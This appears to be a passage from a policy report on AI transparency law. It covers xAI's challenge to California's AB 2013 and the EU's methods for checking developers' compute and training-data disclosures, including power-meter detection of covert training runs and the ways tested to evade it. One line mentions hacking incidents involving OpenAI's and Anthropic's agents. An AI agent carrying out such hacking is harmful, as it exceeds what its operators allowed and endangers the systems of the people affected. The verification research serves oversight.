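AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, but it was introduced only in January 2024 and signed that September. xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023, before it could have known about the law. It released Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 that July, when it knew the duty was coming. Its property claim is therefore much stronger for Grok-1 than for the later two models, though all three may have been trained on some of the same data.

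Even for Grok-1, xAI can't point to a specific promise like the one Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978, and relies instead on general trade-secret law. The Supreme Court didn't treat a general law against leaks by federal officials as a promise to Monsanto. But Monsanto, unlike xAI, had chosen to hand over its data, so the case doesn't give either side a clear answer.

xAI would prefer to avoid this inquiry into expectations. It argues that publishing a secret destroys the owner's right to keep others out and is automatically a taking, like a rule that lets strangers onto a farm. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit refused to extend that automatic rule to trade secrets. It weighed the companies' expectations, the economic harm and the nature of the government's action, and decided that drug makers in a highly regulated industry should have expected disclosure rules. Oregon's law also lets the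 state publish trade secrets only if this is in the public interest, as PYMNTS notes. AB 2013 has no such filter.

California argues that xAI, too, should have expected regulation. This argument is not very convincing for 2023, when almost no American law dealt specifically with generative AI. xAI can also cite *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which another appeals court protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists from a Massachusetts disclosure law, even though tobacco is one of the most heavily regulated industries.

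xAI's factual case is weaker. The company says the statement it posted under AB 2013 reveals no trade secrets, so if California accepts that statement, the state has taken nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic have also posted general statements, and Sokhansanj thinks xAI would have to show why complying would hurt it more than them. California says xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI replies that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial list of sources. xAI could show the judge an example under seal, as AI companies have done with training data in copyright cases.

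California's answer to the property claim makes the speech claim harder for it to answer. If AB 2013 requires little detail, trade secrets are safer, but it is harder to show that the summaries help anyone. Shen and colleagues support better disclosure, but their argument that high-level descriptions don't serve the law's goals in effect helps xAI on this point. xAI, meanwhile, has to persuade the court that the same summary would be a "roadmap" for rivals but useless to customers. Its answer is that rivals have the expertise to use the summary and customers don't. That may be true of ordinary chatbot users, but it is less true of a bank or a newspaper.

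### How long is a high-level summary?

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it requires, or if officials can enforce it however they like. xAI complains that it can't tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages. The statute doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" either. A developer that has crawled a million websites could have one dataset or a million. The twelve topics are also a minimum, so a company could cover all of them and still not know what else to include.

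These criticisms of the drafting are fair, but they are less persuasive as a reason to strike the law down, because "high-level" suggests a short general description and the statute accepts ranges and estimates for the number of data points. Developers still have some reason to worry about misjudging what the law requires. The attorney general had issued no guidance when Sokhansanj wrote in January, and Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the law.

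California could fix this vagueness more easily than the other problems. The EU's phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" was just as vague until the European Commission wrote its template. With a similar form, xAI would know how much to write, and both sides could argue about whether particular fields require it to reveal trade secrets.

### How drafting changes the legal risk

Legislators can reduce the risk of losing in court through choices that earlier laws have already tested.

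| Choice | Effect on a speech claim | Effect on a property claim |
|---|---|---|
| Report confidentially to a regulator | Probably weakens it, though a court may still review the duty | Weakens it greatly, because rivals don't see the report |
| Ask for broad categories instead of an itemised list | Reduces the burden but also the benefit to readers | Weakens it |
| Cover only future models | Little effect | Weakens it, because developers know the rule before they invest |
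| Let developers black out trade secrets | Reduces the burden | Weakens it greatly |
| Ask for facts instead of predictions or opinions | Makes strict scrutiny less likely | Little effect |

A duty to report planned training compute confidentially would be among the legally safest, because the developer would give officials a number before training a future model. In its appeal, xAI itself distinguished reports to the government from disclosure to the public. Officials would still have to keep the figure secret.

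A requirement to publish a list of every work in an existing model's training data would be among the riskiest disclosure requirements. AB 412, a failed California bill, falls between that and the least risky requirements. It would have let copyright owners ask developers whether their works were in the training data. An illustrator could have found out whether a developer had used her pictures without the developer publishing its other sources, but a company that owned millions of works could have learned a good deal about the training data from its requests.

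SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets in their public reports. Sokhansanj calls this kind of provision a safety valve and accepts that it may undercut some of the law's transparency.

### How EU law balances secrecy and disclosure

European law also protects trade secrets, but it doesn't make disclosure depend on compensation, as xAI says the US Constitution does. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to run a business, and legislators can limit both for a public purpose if the limits are proportionate. Disputes are therefore usually about how much a company must disclose and to whom.

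The EU's Court of Justice applied this approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check, and she wanted to know how the check worked. The credit company said the explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court held that the credit company must show the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who would weigh her rights against the company's and decide what she could see.

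The AI Act does some of this weighing in advance. The public summary it requires must allow for the protection of trade secrets, and officials who receive the fuller technical documentation must keep it confidential. A developer could still argue that a particular request goes further than its purpose requires, but it would have trouble using xAI's argument that any forced disclosure of a trade secret without payment is unlawful.

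### Whether federal law could override the states

Congress can override state disclosure laws, either by saying so in a statute or by passing a law that conflicts with them. California could keep a stricter rule if a federal law set only a minimum, but a federal law that barred states from regulating how developers disclose their training data would override AB 2013 even if xAI lost its case.

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national AI disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An agency can override state rules only with powers Congress has given it, and the FCC's powers mainly concern communications such as broadcasting and telephone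 networks. The FCC would struggle to show that those powers extend to a list of training data.

Congress had not overridden the state disclosure laws by early December 2026. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a budget bill's moratorium on state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress again for a national standard. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main proposals before Congress would override stronger state laws.

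A federal disclosure law wouldn't end the constitutional dispute. The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states, so xAI could bring the same speech claim against a national version of AB 2013. xAI's property claim might lead to a different remedy, though. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court refused to block disclosure because the company could sue the federal government for compensation. xAI says California offers no way to claim compensation.

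### What each ruling would settle

If the Ninth Circuit upholds Bernal's refusal, AB 2013 will stay in force and the case will return to him. The court's choice of test may matter most. A published opinion applying *Zauderer* would make most factual disclosure laws in the western states much easier to defend, while one applying the middle test would still require states to justify each law with evidence.

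If the court sides with xAI, the effect will depend on its reasons. California could respond to a ruling on vagueness by writing a clearer form. It could respond to a ruling on property by letting developers black out secrets or by exempting older models. A ruling that compulsory public disclosures about AI models get strict scrutiny would be much harder to address. Transformer reports fears that such a ruling could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Courts in New York and Illinois wouldn't have to follow it, because those states are outside the Ninth Circuit, but developers would cite it there.

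The Supreme Court could change the law nationwide through the Oregon drug case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026) lists two questions: whether the middle test applies to product-specific reporting rules, and whether companies in highly regulated industries can expect to keep their trade secrets. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in June the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case. If they decline, *Stolfi* will remain binding only in the western states. If they hear the case and reject *Stolfi*, California will lose the decision Bernal relied on. The coalition supporting California says that two older Ninth Circuit rulings would still justify the *Zauderer* test, but those rulings would help only if the Supreme Court left them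 in force.

How much AB 2013 requires xAI to reveal depends on evidence about its datasets and on what California will accept as a summary. None of these rulings would necessarily decide it, and Bernal won't take up those questions until the appeal is over.

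## Whether anyone can check what developers report

A developer could train a model with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP but tell the European Commission that it used 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold, and so avoid the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Another developer might leave a pirated library out of its summary of training data. Users would be unlikely to notice either lie, so the rules depend on someone else being able to detect it.

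### Testing a compute figure

The easiest check compares two calculations of the compute used in a training run, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission that shares its title with Heim and Koessler's paper, would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. Honest calculations can differ by a factor of two, so this check would miss the false report above, in which the true figure is only 1.7 times the reported one. The developer also supplies all the inputs, so it could adjust them until the two results matched.

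It would have more trouble explaining its chip-hours. A run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 10.5 million hours on H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed. Suppose the AI Office learns the number of hours but not the chips' utilisation, the share of peak speed they achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs. The Office can work out the range:

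10.5 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

10.5 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Even the lower result is above the EU's threshold. To defend its report, the developer would have to claim a utilisation of 24%, which is low enough to invite questions. The uncertainty matters more for smaller runs. For runs of about 5.6 to 9.4 million hours, the range includes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Office would need to know the utilisation to tell whether the model was above the threshold. The 30% margin of error that the European Commission (2025) allows would also let a developer honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP after using slightly more than 10²⁵.

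A dishonest developer could understate the hours too, so officials need records from somebody else. Cloud bills are the obvious source for rented chips, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission would struggle to demand the bills. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests encouraging developers to ask their cloud companies for the data and submit it as proof.

If a developer has its own data centre, its electricity bill can serve a similar purpose. By Epoch AI's formula, an H100 and its share of the servers and cooling draw at most about 1.4 kilowatts. The true run would therefore use up to 14,400 megawatt-hours, while a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the same utilisation would use up to 8,700. However, the developer could attribute the difference to running its chatbot.

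Inspectors could test that reply by adding up everything the chips were supposedly doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. The operator declares its jobs, and inspectors re-run parts of them and check whether enough capacity is left over for a hidden training run. Chips often repeat operations to save memory, which complicates the count. The Commission's guidelines let developers leave the repeats out, so a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A dishonest developer could pass off a hidden run as repeated operations, although re-running a sample of its work should show how much repetition there was.

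### Reading the power meter

Training also makes a data centre's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. In most large runs, all the chips compute for a moment and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Running a chatbot produces no such rhythm because the workload changes constantly as questions arrive.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a building's main power supply could detect AI training. In simulated five-minute recordings, their software detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed only two readings a second, and the operator would not control it.

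They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. The only one that defeated the software was varying the amount of work in each cycle so much that the rhythm blurred. At its strongest, this method hid training in up to 73% of the recordings, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale experiments, a model trained this way also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same quality.

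These are promising results for a cheap device, but nobody has yet repeated them with measurements from a real data centre full of AI chips. Other computing jobs with a similar rhythm would cause false alarms. The meter also shows that training took place without showing how much. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses this harder question by deriving an upper limit on the hidden computation that a given power record allows. Even without an exact total, meter readings could be evidence against the developer's claim in the example if the training rhythm continued for weeks after the stated end date.

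### What outsiders can estimate

Researchers without access to bills or meters have to work from what companies publish. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that training iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip. From that figure, Epoch AI estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP by assuming a number format and a utilisation of 30%. The estimate would have been 1.35 × 10²² FLOP at 50% utilisation.

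When a company publishes less, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This method overestimates the compute of developers that train models unusually efficiently. Kaplan disclosed that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high, which this bias may partly explain.

Epoch AI expects its "confident" estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the truth nine times out of ten, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and its "speculative" ones, such as the estimate for GPT-4, within a factor of 31. If a speculative estimate is 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶, a range that includes both the EU and the American thresholds for general models.

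Compute estimates are also scarcest for closed models, which matter most. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined 62 AI systems and found a compute estimate for all 35 with downloadable parameters, but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones. Outsiders might notice if a company understated its compute a hundredfold, but they have little chance of catching a 1.7-fold understatement.

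### Testing a model for a particular text

Fewer outsiders hold records of training data, because developers collect so much of it free from the web. A novelist who suspects that a company used her book can try a membership test on the finished model. As *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) explains, models often predict text from their training data with more confidence than other text. A tester gives the model a page of the novel and measures how well it predicts each word. Unusually accurate predictions suggest that the page was in the training data.

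It is hard to decide what counts as unusually good, because the tester needs to know how well the model would have predicted the page without training on it. The first researchers to use these tests trained imitation models with and without the text in question, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025). Nobody can afford to do that for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

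A tester might instead compare the novel with books published after the model's training ended. But if the novel is from 2019, the model may predict it better only because other text in its training data contained the slang and politics of 2019. *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data*, a 2024 paper by Jie Zhang and three colleagues, discusses this problem.

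The signal is even weaker in large models, because they train on so much text, and on each piece so few times, that any one page leaves little trace. Newer tests therefore combine weak signals from a collection of texts, which helps a newspaper with 100,000 articles much more than a poet with ten poems. Someone could also tamper with the results by planting misleading text in the training data, a weakness that *What Really is a Member?* (2025) explores.

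If a model recites several pages of a novel, that is much better evidence that it was trained on the text, though the text may have come from a pirated copy or a fan site instead of the official edition. Website owners can also prepare a test in advance by writing 1,000 random sentences, publishing one and keeping the other 999 secret. If a model later assigns the published sentence the highest probability of all, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that this is a coincidence. The test works only if the owner can see the model's probabilities, and it may fail if the sentence appeared only once in the training data.

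A negative result from a membership test proves very little, because a model can train on a page and retain no detectable trace of it. These tests therefore cannot confirm that a developer removed pirated books or respected an opt-out.

### Records that prove what a model learned from

Developers could make checking easier by keeping tamper-proof records while they train. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips log their own activity, that inspectors read the logs regularly, and that governments track who owns the chips. The scheme could expose understated compute and secret training runs, but it assumes inspectors can find all the chips and nobody has tampered with them. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, the necessary technology was unavailable in 2025 and would probably need a concerted effort by governments and chipmakers around the world.

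The same year, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to check what developers report about training data. The developer saves copies of the model during training, along with an ordered list of the data. Models briefly overfit to recent text, so a checker can test whether each copy is unusually good at predicting the data it had supposedly just seen. According to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), this method rarely detects unlisted data if the developer also trains on everything in the list. A developer using a pirated library would leave it off the list.

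Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, give a much stronger guarantee. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme called ZkAudit that uses them. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to a specific model and training data without disclosing either, and proves that the model was trained on that data. An auditor can later ask a question about the data, such as how many pages came from a particular website, and get an answer that the developer can't fake.

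The obstacle is the computing time these proofs require. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove one training update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, proving each update of Llama 3.1 405B could take about 11 hours, and a large training run needs many updates.

Liu and Sharma's own method needs far less computation because it checks only a sample of training updates. For each update, a program records fingerprints of the model and the data, and chains the records together so that nobody can alter one later without breaking the chain. A checker then replays a random selection of updates. If a checker replayed 1% of them, an undeclared dataset that took 500 updates would have a 99% chance of turning up in at least one replay, while a pirated novel that fit in one update would have a 1% chance.

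The method was tested on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, it made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory. A 19% slowdown would add about $2.7 million to a $14 million training run. The largest model tested was about 200 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, so the next step is to try the method on larger models. The practical version depends on the developer being unable to modify a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines, and a large company would have the skill and the motive to try.

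A record of this kind cannot establish where a file came from. A novel has the same fingerprint whether the developer bought it or took it from a pirate site, and the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* decided which copying was lawful based on that difference. An inspector still needs receipts, licences and download logs to establish provenance.

### What the AI Office can demand

Inspectors can use the law to get information that no outside test could provide. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission ask a model provider for its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. Outside lawyers may submit the answer, but the company remains fully responsible if the answer is false. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the same maximum fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information as for breaking the Act's other rules on model providers,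 if the company acted intentionally or negligently.

The European Commission can also examine the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request access to things including the model's parameters, its source code and the machines hosting it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, and can make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the inspectors are doing. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market while it investigates. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its findings.

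With this access, inspectors could count a closed model's parameters exactly and run better membership tests than the novelist could. But the regulation's list covers the model and the machines that host it, and doesn't mention the training data or the training chips. To check those, inspectors would probably have to use the Commission's power to request information and trust the reply, unless they could compare it with someone else's records.

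The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, after checking their ties to AI companies. This is the closest the EU rules come to an outside audit, though the Commission decides when an evaluation takes place. A yearly audit of chip purchases, cloud invoices and electricity bills would be a useful addition. Accountants already examine such records, and they wouldn't need to see how the model works.

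Whistleblowers may be the best protection against a carefully planned lie, because even if a company makes all its documents consistent, it can't easily hide the truth from the people who ran the training. EU law protects employees from retaliation when they report breaches of the AI Act. Companies that build on a model are also well placed to complain, because they are likely to notice when its documentation doesn't match its behaviour.

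### The staff available

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit using these powers had 36 people. The Commission's figure is slightly higher. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The *New York Times* also put the unit at about 40 people in September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

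Forty people are enough to check paperwork. An official who read two training-data summaries a day could get through all 80 in eight weeks. But if each evaluation took six people three months, a unit of 36 could complete only 24 a year, even if nobody worked on anything else. The unit also has to deal with emergencies, such as the hacking incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

The Office has had trouble recruiting. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared its €46.5 million budget with the £100 million Britain's AI Security Institute started with. The Office plans to hire 53 more people, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, but some of them will run a sandbox for testing new systems. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, Mätzler reports.

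California has less capacity still for checking training data, since AB 2013 gives the job to no agency.

### From easy to hard

The table ranks the main disclosure items by how easily somebody could catch a false answer.

| Item | Best available check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer filled in every field | Read the form | A complete form can still be false |
| Number of parameters | Count them in the model | Needs access if the model is closed |
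| Test results | Run the tests again | Results vary with the testers' methods |
| Chip-hours and energy | Cloud and electricity bills | Bills also cover other work |
| Training compute | Chip-hours and utilisation, compared with the model's design | Differences below about twofold may be honest |
| Number of training tokens | Divide compute by six times the parameters | Counts repeated text more than once |
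| Websites crawled | Site owners' visitor logs | A visit doesn't prove that the developer used the page |
| Whether a particular work was used | Search the training data | Outsiders can only test the model, with weak results |
| Where the data came from, and under what rights | Receipts, licences and download logs | The developer holds most of the records |
| That the developer did not use certain data | Whistleblowers, or records kept during training | No test of the finished model can prove it |

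Inspectors can use figures they have confirmed to check others. If they have confirmed that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, Meta can't plausibly report training it on 5 trillion tokens, because training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

The ranking suggests that developers should have to report chip-hours, utilisation and energy alongside every compute figure. These are easy to provide, and together they make a false total much harder to maintain. The EU's documentation form already has fields for most of them.

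Legislators would gain more from requiring better records of training data than from requiring longer descriptions of it. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, points out that nobody outside the company confirms any of the boxes it ticks in its summary. If developers had to keep crawler logs, receipts and dataset fingerprints, inspectors could examine them when a complaint arrived. Developers could keep these records confidential until then.

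Some items are worth requiring even though they are hard to check. One example is whether a developer trained on its users' conversations. The answer is yes or no, many employees would know if it was false, and the fine for a false answer could be large. A vague description such as "a variety of sources" is worth much less, because no inspector could show that it was wrong.

### A trial of the checks

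The most convincing trial would give inspectors a mixture of true and false reports without telling them which were which. A few universities and companies could train a set of models and keep full records. The organisers would then alter some of the reports, for example by cutting the compute figure by a fifth or a half, or by leaving out a training run or a dataset. Inspectors would get only the documents and access that the law allows, and the organisers would count how many false reports they caught and how many true reports they wrongly judged false.

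Measuring the rate of false accusations requires a large sample. If inspectors wrongly accused nobody in 30 honest reports, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. They would need about 300 honest reports with no false accusations to be confident that the rate was below 1%. Most of these reports could cover small models, with a few on large models to test whether the methods still worked at that size.

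Membership tests need to be tried on pairs of models that differ only in whether they were trained on a given set of books. Power meters could be tested at a real data centre that switches between training and other work on a secret schedule, which would replace Kimpson and colleagues' simulations with measurements.

The AI Office could already choose ten compute reports at random, ask for the bills for that compute, and publish how many reports didn't match. The FDA made similar random checks of food labels in 1994.
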